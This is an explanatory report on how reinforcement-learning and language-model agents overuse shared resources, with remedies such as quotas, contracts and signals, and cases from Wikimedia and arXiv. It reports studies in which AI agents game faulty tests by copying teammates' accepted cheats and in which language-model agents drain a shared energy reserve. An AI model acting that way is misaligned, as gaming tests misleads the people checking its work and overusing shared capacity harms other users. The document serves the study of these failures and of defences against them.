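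In Harvest, the apples ran out sooner at first, as the agents learned to collect them efficiently. Later in training they lasted longer, eventually for all 500 steps of an episode. Most groups almost stopped using their beam, which in this version only sends its target to a random spot on the map, so fighting does not explain the recovery. The networks had no recurrent layer, so the agents learned restraint alongside others without memory.

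The comparison groups, which also trained on a group objective, learned to sustain the apples too, so fairness alone doesn't explain the recovery. The fairness setting mainly affected how evenly agents shared the apples, and raising it above 1 made training unstable. Xu and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the method leads to Nash equilibria. In these equilibria, no agent can raise the group's objective by changing only its own policy, but an agent might still raise its own reward by eating the last apple. The proof also assumes that agents see the full state of the game.

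The influence reward and the self-referenced preferences, discussed in the section on recurrent memory, are remedies that also change what agents learn from. Both need information about the other agents during training.

### A common timetable

Agents can sometimes do better without any change to their rewards. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) gave groups of up to 64 agents a counter that rose to a fixed maximum and then restarted. The counter had no connection to the resource.

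The game was a simulated fishery with no map. Each agent chose an effort between 0 and 1 and learned with PPO from its own income. It saw only its previous effort, its previous reward and the signal, not the stock or what the others did. The same effort caught more when fish were plentiful, so a group that kept the stock alive but low could still earn little.

Let S be the size at which the stock would settle without fishing. If n agents fish at full effort, they take a share n/(2S) of the fish each step. They therefore catch every fish in one step if S is n/2 or less, while the stock survives constant full effort if S is above about 0.79n. For eight agents, these limits are 4 and 6.3. With the signal, eight agents learned to sustain a stock with S at about 2.5, which they could have wiped out in a single step at any time.

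The signal raised the group's income by 258% on average across the settings and let groups sustain the stock over a 46% wider range of scarcity. It helped most when fish were scarce, and the gain eventually fell below 10% in settings where even full effort could not exhaust the stock.

The agents used the signal to take turns. In one group of four, two agents fished on the values 1 and 3 and the other two on 2 and 4. Without the signal, all four fished at every step, at about 40% effort. In another test, two agents with a three-value signal each fished on one value and both rested on the third, which gave the stock time to recover. The signal's maximum value didn't have to match the group size. With 32 agents, maximum values from 16 to 48 all helped.

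The remedy hardly involves memory. Agents with and without the signal remembered the same single step, and the signal contained no record of anything. It helped because independent agents could act on the same information. Recurrent agents might create their own timetable by counting steps from the start of an episode, since they would all begin counting together.

But a timetable cannot stop an agent from fishing out of turn. In Harvest, rest periods would also not restore a bare patch. The method doesn't work with every training algorithm either. When Danassis and colleagues used the DDPG algorithm, no group learned to sustain the stock, with or without the signal.

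### One program for every agent

A designer can also supply a timetable. In Gallego (2026), *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, a language model writes a program that controls every agent in the game. The program receives the full state of the map and the ID number of the agent it is controlling, so agents can do different jobs even though they all run the same program.

Gallego used two language models. One, either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the program, tested it and revised it. The other, Claude Opus 4.6, acted as a researcher. It rewrote the first model's instructions, feedback and helper functions, and kept the changes that raised a chosen score. In some runs the score was the group's total reward, and in others it was the return of the worst-off agent. The games were Gathering and a version of Cleanup with ten agents, in which each use of the cleaning beam costs 1.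 The Cleanup averages were:

| Set-up | Program written by | Group reward per step | Return of worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, designed by hand | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.93 | −159 |
| Original, designed by hand | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.86 | −151 |
| Redesigned for the total | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.20 | −211 |
| Redesigned for the total | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.12 | −196 |
| Redesigned for the worst-off | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.16 | 290 |
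| Redesigned for the worst-off | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.57 | 179 |

When the researcher model worked towards the total, it had some agents clean all the time, and they ended with large losses. When it worked towards the worst-off agent, it usually proposed shifts based on

(agent number + number of shifts completed) mod 10,

where "mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10. Suppose that agents with a result of 0 or 1 clean and that the agents' numbers run from 0 to 9. Agents 0 and 1 take the first shift, 9 and 0 the second, and 8 and 9 the third. Three of the four runs for the worst-off agent used a rotation of this kind. In the fourth, all the agents switched together between cleaning and eating, depending on how dirty the river was. With Gemini, fairness cost the group only about 1% of its reward.

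The rotation needs a clock but no memory of what anyone did. However, the design process included a memory, since the researcher model could consult a record of earlier changes and their scores.

Gallego describes this cooperation as "a joint-optimization outcome, not an equilibrium under individual rationality." One program controls all ten agents, so none can choose to skip its cleaning shift. If each agent could pick its own program, an agent that stayed in the orchard while the others kept to the rotation would avoid the penalty for cleaning and have more time to eat. The result shows that a good schedule exists and that a language model can find it, but not that self-interested agents would follow it.

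### Contracts, mediators and repetition

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested remedies that leave agents self-interested and free to choose. Six language-model agents, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, played four small games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each of two players gains by slightly undercutting the other's price. The researchers told every agent to maximize its own points, and compared four additions to the games:

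- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round, and see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see a new partner's recent record. In one version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** A player can let a mediator choose for it. Everyone knows in advance what the mediator will do, depending on who has delegated.
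- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

The agents themselves proposed and voted on the terms of mediation and contracts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and a lone cooperator 0. A mediator could cooperate if both players delegate to it and defect on behalf of a player that delegates alone. A player whose partner delegates then gets 2 by delegating too, but at most 1 by refusing. A contract could require a lone defector to pay its partner 2. This leaves the defector with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so each player earns more by cooperating, whatever the other does.

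The researchers rescaled the results so that 0 means the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. They also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common:

| Addition to the game | Average score | After better-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
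| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition, which relies on memory, raised cooperation a great deal but came third, behind contracts and mediation. Its score is uncertain by 0.14 in either direction, so its lead over reputation is clearer than its gap to mediation. Once better-earning models had spread, repetition did almost as well as contracts, because the models that had kept cooperation down earned less and became rare.

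Reputation also depends on memory, but it did much worse. Agents were less willing to cooperate with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, and adding the records of earlier partners lowered the score further. In additional tests with the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents cooperated more under reputation when the record was shorter, but the length of the record made no difference under repetition. This partly matches the effect Liu and colleagues found with long histories.

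Tewolde and colleagues prove that, as in the folk theorem, cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller form of reputation, although universal defection is still an equilibrium too. The differences in the table therefore reflect what these models achieved rather than what the rules allowed.

None of the four games has a resource to deplete, but the four-cell Harvest patch shows what a contract would have to do in a game that does. With two sharers and three apples standing, an agent gains 0.5 by stripping the patch if the other holds back, and about 1.5 if the other is stripping it too. If an agent that strips the patch alone has to transfer more than 1.5 to the other, each agent does better by holding back, whatever the other does. Neither agent needs memory for this, but somebody has to see who took the apples and be able to enforce the transfer.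 In *CoopEval*, the software could do both because it had access to every action and transferred the points itself.

### The remedies compared

The table also includes the remedies from earlier sections. "In training" means the requirement applies only while the agents are learning.

| Remedy | What it changes | Does it need memory? | What it must observe or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion with the time-out beam | How many agents harvest, and where | No | A way to remove rivals, and ideally a territory that is easy to guard |
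| Inequity aversion | Each agent's reward | A short one, the fading totals | Every agent's recent reward, and in Harvest a way to fine |
| Shared or fairness-weighted reward | What each agent learns to maximize | No | All agents' rewards, in training |
| Influence reward | Each agent's reward | Unclear, since every tested agent had an LSTM | The others' policies or actions, in training |
| Self-referenced preferences | How training credits each action | No, though a GRU helped in Clean Up | The others' views and actions, in training |
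| Reputation | How others treat an agent, and sometimes its reward | Yes, a record of conduct | Who did what, and who is who |
| Advantage Alignment | How training credits each action | A running total, in training | The others' rewards, in training |
| Common signal | When each agent harvests | No | A signal that all agents can see |
| One program for all | Every agent's behaviour at once | No | The full map and every agent |
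| Repetition | The later cost of defecting now | Yes, of recent rounds | Past actions, and partners that meet again |
| Mediation | Who chooses the action | No | Who has delegated, and a mediator that keeps to its plan |
| Contracts | The payoffs themselves | No | Each agent's actions, and payments that somebody can enforce |

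## How far the results apply to deployed AI systems that share a resource

Deployed AI systems already use resources that others need, such as the servers of open websites, services with usage limits, shared computing, and the time of people who review papers or maintain software. How closely each resembles the Harvest orchard depends on whether one user's consumption leaves less for others, how the resource recovers, and whether an owner can keep users out.

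| Resource | Is use rival? | How does it recover? | Can an owner exclude users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server capacity of an open website | Only when traffic nears the limit | As soon as traffic falls | Partly, if it can identify them |
| Service with a usage limit | Yes | At the next reset | Yes, with accounts or keys |
| Shared computing | When demand exceeds capacity | As soon as a job ends | Usually |
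| Shared energy reserve | Yes | Gradually, depending on how much is left | Usually |
| Attention of reviewers and maintainers | Yes | New hours every week, but backlogs remain and volunteers may quit | Yes, but screening also takes time |

Few of the resources that deployed AI systems share can be permanently destroyed by overuse, as a patch of apples in Harvest can. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives the example of a team of agents that share a pool of credits for an online service. The pool refills every day. Each agent finishes its own task faster by using credits freely, so the credits run out early and every agent has to stop, including those that used little.

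This is overharvesting, but restraint has a different purpose here. Leaving an apple unpicked helps other apples grow, but credits left over at the reset are worth nothing. If ten agents want 150 credits each and the pool holds 1,000, the best plan is to spend all 1,000 on the most valuable work, so somebody has to decide which 500 credits' worth of work can wait.

### Crawlers and Wikimedia's servers

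AI companies collect web pages with crawlers, programs that download them automatically. Downloading an article takes server and network capacity, though it doesn't use up the article. According to *Mining the commons*, the bandwidth used for multimedia downloads from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, rose by 50% from January 2024, and bots accounted for 65% of the foundation's resource-intensive traffic. The foundation says in a slide presentation that crawlers also visit its bug tracker and code review platform.

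A crawler's request often takes more resources to serve than a reader's. According to heise's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia*, Wikimedia keeps copies of popular content in several data centres and sends requests for rarely read content to a central one. In the simplest case, if 1,000 people read the same article, the central data centre sends it out once, but if a crawler downloads 1,000 obscure articles, the centre has to send out every one.

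This load leaves less room for sudden demand from people. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day, and many people also played a 90-minute video of a 1980 presidential debate. According to the Foundation's account in The Signpost (2025), a newspaper for Wikipedia's volunteers, network traffic doubled, and a few of Wikimedia's internet connections were full for about an hour, so some pages loaded slowly. People caused the surge, but heise reports that the Foundation blamed AI scrapers for the trouble, presumably because the scrapers had already taken up much of the spare capacity.

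The incentives are those of a commons. Suppose one company sends a tenth of the bot traffic. If it halves its crawling, the resource-intensive load falls by only about 3%, but it alone has to collect its data more slowly. If every company did the same, the load would fall by about a third.

A company's staff decide what to crawl and how fast, and an ordinary crawler follows those settings. Even a perfect memory of past slowdowns wouldn't change the crawler's behavior unless its operator wanted it to slow down. The server's capacity also comes back as soon as the traffic drops.

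A slower harm would look more like Cleanup, where somebody has to maintain what others consume. The Foundation says that AI companies often use its content without sufficient attribution, and that attribution is key to attracting new contributors. If fewer readers learn where the text came from, fewer may become editors. This is plausible, but the traffic figures don't measure it.

Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others have agreed to pay Wikimedia for access. *Mining the commons* accepts that charging for heavy use can look like overdue cost recovery, but warns that it comes close to enclosure, the fencing-off of a shared resource for private gain. An open site therefore has a reason not to restrict access as much as it could.

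### Moderators' time at arXiv

arXiv is the largest server for preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review. Volunteer moderators screen the submissions. The site received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, which announced a new limit. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

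From October 1, 2026, a preprint server limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

The increase was 4.4%, but October has an extra day, so the daily average rose by only about 1%. Submissions had grown by an average of about 2.8% per month over the previous two years. The cap didn't bring submissions down that month, but one month's total can't show how many there would have been without it.

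A limit per person cannot hold down the total if the number of people grows or if they share their allowances. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, and predicted that large collaborations would take turns submitting. Ten co-authors could submit 20 papers a month between them.

The total may also be the wrong measure of success. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told the journalist Gault (2026) that a relatively small share of authors sent in many low-quality papers and took up a disproportionate part of moderators' time. As a result, other authors' papers could wait days or weeks. The cap could relieve moderators by reducing this group's submissions, even if other authors sent in more. To find out, arXiv would have to compare moderation time and delays before and after the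 change.

Here, too, a researcher decides whether to submit a paper, even if an AI system wrote much of it. AI has made papers faster to produce, much as training made the first Harvest agents faster at finding apples, but screening still depends on volunteers. An author who remembers last month's delays has little reason to hold back, because withholding one paper would have reduced September's submissions by about 0.0025%.

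Unlike the Harvest agents, arXiv could change the rules, and it repeatedly did. In late 2025 it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review. From January 2026, new authors needed an endorsement from an established author, where an academic email address had previously been enough. In May it announced one-year bans for researchers who submitted AI "slop". CERN Courier reports that some suspended authors can return only with work that has passed peer review, and that this restriction typically ends after three such papers.

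Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's cap limits the pace of science to what volunteers have time to handle. With AI tools, a researcher can now get from one question to the next in days, and people still choose the questions and judge the results. Unlike Harvest agents, arXiv could increase the supply of the shared resource, which here is moderator time. arXiv presents its cap as a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools.

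Rejected submissions count towards the limit, as Avasthi also mentions. This gives authors with several papers a reason to send their best two. An author with only one weak paper loses nothing under this rule.

arXiv's automated service, through which programs request data, is under pressure as well. In May 2026, Maltzan (2026), in *Quick Update on API Usage and Rate Limits*, told its users that very high usage had forced arXiv to postpone any increase in its rate limits. The notice also said that arXiv would probably introduce keys, which would let it tell users apart.

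### Agents that compete for capacity and energy

In both cases, people decide how quickly to use the resource. Experiments in which language models make that decision themselves show what might happen as companies hand more of these decisions to agents.

In some of these experiments, the resource has the same capacity at every step, however much agents used before. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), agents repeatedly decide, without communicating, whether to request one unit of computing power, energy or bandwidth. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) uses a similar design in which agents know neither the capacity nor the number of rivals, and lose something with each attempt.

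Suppose three agents share a supply of two units per step. If each agent independently requests one unit with probability two thirds, average demand equals supply, but in about 30% of steps all three ask at once and exceed it. A schedule in which one agent rests at each step would prevent this. Memory could help the agents settle into such a schedule, but they have no stock to preserve.

A price can divide fixed capacity without a timetable. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Zhang and Chen (2026) set the price per unit at the sum of all bids divided by the capacity. If two agents bid 5 each for 10 units, the price is 1 and each gets 5 units. If both double their bids, the price doubles and each still gets 5 units, so the agents waste money by competing but do not deplete the resource.

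*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses a setup closer to Harvest. Four copies of one model manage separate electricity supplies and draw on a common reserve. Each has instructions to keep its own service running. The agents cannot talk to each other or see what the others have put in or taken out. They can store energy privately, contribute to the reserve, or cut their own demand.

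The reserve refills by a logistic rule. If S is the amount of energy in it, K its capacity and r the growth rate, the refill per round is

r × S × (1 − S/K).

The reserve refills fastest when it is half full. With a capacity K of 100 and a growth rate r of 0.4, it gains 10 units per round at 50 but only 6.4 at 20, so drawing it down too far also slows its recovery. Heavy use and deep discharge can also reduce its capacity.

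The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. All three preserved the reserve when total demand was no higher than the greatest possible refill, and all three overused it when demand was higher. When demand was 20% above that level, the group would have had to go without a sixth of the energy it wanted in order to stay within the greatest refill. But requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times the greatest refill, about equal to the agents' full demand. The averages for individual models ranged from 1.04 to 1.48. The reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds.

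The researchers calculated that purely self-interested users with a discount factor of 0.95 would sustain the reserve, so self-interest alone did not make this failure unavoidable. The models behaved like much less patient users, even though they would need the reserve later. Like the managers in Moxnes's fishery, they harmed a resource that they had good reason to protect. Better information or instructions might therefore help more here than in a crowded Harvest orchard, where an agent can gain by overharvesting.

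### When users copy what works

A language model may start out more restrained than a trained Harvest agent, but its users can change how it acts. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces this problem with the example of a rate-limited service that many AI assistants share. Each assistant can request as much as possible for its user or hold back, and heavy use slows the service for everyone.

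Researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for three games, first in words and then as code, with either a collective or a selfish attitude. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who scored higher. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate the population, and everyone did poorly.

Their resource game helps explain why size matters. In each round, each of the n agents takes 1/(2n) of the stock if it holds back and 1/n if it doesn't. If a share s of the capacity is left after the harvest, it grows to s + 2s(1 − s), up to the full capacity. If every agent holds back, half of a full stock is left and grows back completely, but if none does, the stock is gone after one round.

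These rules imply that a stock survives indefinitely only if more than two thirds of the agents hold back. In a group of four where all but one always hold back, the greedy agent earns only about 15% more over the game's 20 rounds than it would by holding back, because it also depletes its own supply. In a group of 64, it earns about 97% more, because one agent's greed hardly affects the stock. Users who copy high earners will therefore find greed much more attractive in the larger group, until too many have copied it.

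In the simulation, users compare results and choose different instructions. No model's weights change, and no agent needs to remember anything between games. The researchers also see an advantage in fixed strategies because developers can read and test them before use.

### Learning from misconduct

Agents that share a record of one another's work can learn bad conduct from it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming tasks rather than a shared resource, so one agent's cheating took nothing from the others.

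Each task included a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were instructed not to cheat on the tests and could report the fault instead. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file that listed its teammates' earlier programs and whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

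These figures are for GPT-5.6-Luna, the main model in the study. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model and both small open models that Vaid tested. It did not appear in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Rejecting a cheat only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked better if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it.

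Vaid suggests that the record gives agents both a sign of permission and a working method. The method matters less for a common resource, since any agent can work out how to take more, but permission could still matter. In one comparison, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when merely told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such message.

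In the altered Harvest game of Guo and colleagues, an agent that saw others strip patches had a selfish reason to do the same. In Vaid's tasks, agents copied a teammate's cheating even though it gave them no such reason. Where agents share a scarce resource, imitation might therefore add to overharvesting that has already begun for other reasons, but nobody has tested this combination.

Written notes passed on little of the effect to a new agent. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

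### Games and deployments compared

The first Harvest experiment had twelve agents, while an open website can have millions of users. The group-size condition derived for Harvest and the resource game of Willis, Zhao and colleagues both suggest that larger groups are more likely to overharvest. Turnover also makes overharvesting more likely, because a user that will not return loses nothing when the resource later fails. The point about turnover is an inference from the theory of repeated games, since most of the experiments kept the same agents throughout.

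Many deployed agents are copies of a few models, but there is little evidence that copies will cooperate. Teams of five identical models stripped the orchard, and four identical models drained the energy reserve. The ten agents in Gallego's experiment did share the cleaning fairly, but one program controlled them all. The same study also shows the risk of central control. Under a method that improved only the prompt, the program could end up sending every agent to clean, which treated them equally but caused a heavy loss because none of them ate.

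Copies can also react to the same signal at the same moment, which makes sudden peaks in use more likely, whatever the effect on average use. Reid and colleagues describe how a small price cut could send a large population of shopping agents to one seller, which would then raise its price and send them all to the next. Similarly, if thousands of copies get an error from an overloaded service and all retry exactly one minute later, they will overload it again.

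Harvest agents learn to harvest greedily over thousands of episodes with one resource, whereas a deployed model usually starts using a particular service with fixed weights and instructions written by someone else. This difference may delay the collapse of the resource, but a model that isn't instructed to conserve can overlook the need to. In experiments by Piche and colleagues, further training on each agent's own reward made language models greedier. Users could have the same effect without any training if they copy high earners.

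An agent using an online service may notice only that the service has become slow, so it can't identify whoever caused the slowdown and withhold cooperation from them. But it also can't copy misconduct it doesn't see. The service's owner usually has logs of every request, so it is more practical for the owner to respond than for other users to do so.

An agent in the games keeps the same colour or letter throughout an episode, but a company outside them can take on a new identity by opening another account or starting another agent. Reid and colleagues note that a reputation system fails if agents can return under a new identity. Overharvesting is therefore more likely outside the games. It can happen even when nobody hides who they are, as co-authors can take turns under arXiv's cap.

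Most deployments have no announced last round, which removes the incentive to take everything just before the end. However, an individual agent may exist for only one task and have no reason to preserve capacity for later. The energy experiment suggests that having a reason is not always enough, since its agents depended on the reserve in later rounds and drained it anyway. The time horizon in deployment could therefore either reduce or increase overuse.

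Owners and operators are the main reason to expect less overharvesting in practice. Harvest agents can exclude one another only by spending time on attacks, whereas a service can easily refuse requests, and its staff can write new rules or add capacity. Reid and colleagues cite research showing that monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated sanctions can sustain real commons. Under their framework, one organisation can control all its own agents, and several can agree on common rules, but no single authority can set limits for everyone on the open internet.

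### The limits of gridworld evidence

There are good reasons not to draw conclusions about web servers from agents that collect apples. A patch stripped of apples stays bare, but an overloaded server recovers within minutes. The agents are also rewarded only for collecting apples, whereas companies that run AI agents have to consider contracts, customers and laws.

Results vary even within the games. Switching from deep Q-learning to PPO can prevent the recovery in the same orchard, so the size of any effect there is weak evidence about what would happen in a shared computing cluster. Documented cases of autonomous agents depleting a shared resource in ordinary use are also hard to find. In the Wikimedia and arXiv cases, people decided how much to take.

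The games are better evidence about incentives than about rates. For example, large groups have difficulty cooperating in mathematical models, gridworlds and games between language models, although these differ in almost every other way. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite, supports the related point that testing agents one at a time cannot always reveal how a group will fail.

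### What an operator can do

The most reliable step is to enforce a quota in software. Reid and colleagues argue that an organisation whose agents hold back voluntarily will lose out to those whose agents don't, as happened to the Claude agent in the mixed OpenHarvest team. The operator should limit total use and divide that limit among users, because arXiv's experience suggests that a limit per person does not by itself control the total.

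A quota should count whatever is scarce. For Wikimedia, a request that reaches the central data centre could count for more than a request for a popular page. For reviewers, minutes of attention matter more than the number of submissions. An operator can also charge for heavy use, so that those who gain most from it pay for it. But prices favour users with money, so a public site may prefer to offer a free allowance and charge only for use above it.

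Quotas and charges both require the operator to know who is using the service. Keys should belong to an accountable person or organisation rather than to each agent. If every agent gets 100 requests, a company can get 1,000 more by starting ten more agents. Identifying users can also improve their conduct directly, as it did for the human groups in Cleanup.

Instructions are easy to add, and one sentence stating the sustainable limit made a large difference in the fishery game of Piatti and colleagues. The energy agents received no such figure. An operator can publish the current limit in a form that agents can read. It can also assign agents different times for large jobs, which would serve the same purpose as the common signal in the simulated fishery.

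If the resource refills more slowly as it runs down, the operator should restrict use early. For a reserve that refills logistically, that means before it falls below half its capacity. Reid and colleagues recommend automatic limits that tighten in stages, with trigger points kept secret so that agents can't plan around them.

Anyone who gives agents a shared memory should control what goes into it. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and getting warnings to a team before then. For a shared resource, a comparable precaution would be to record each quota violation together with its penalty, so that other agents don't take the violation as permission to exceed their own quotas. This is a guess based on a different kind of task, so an operator should test it first.

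Tests should resemble the conditions in which failures have appeared. They should involve several agents, since models that seldom cheated alone cheated in teams. Teams should include different models, because Claude's agent stopped leaving apples to regrow when its partners were not copies of itself. Tests should also run for repeated rounds, because cleaning became less widely shared over the trials in most teams, and the agents shouldn't know which round is the last. Demand should slightly exceed supply, because the energy agents appeared safe until demand was higher than supply. If the other agents belong to different companies, Reid and colleagues suggest joint tests in a shared environment, or simulated partners where joint tests aren't possible.
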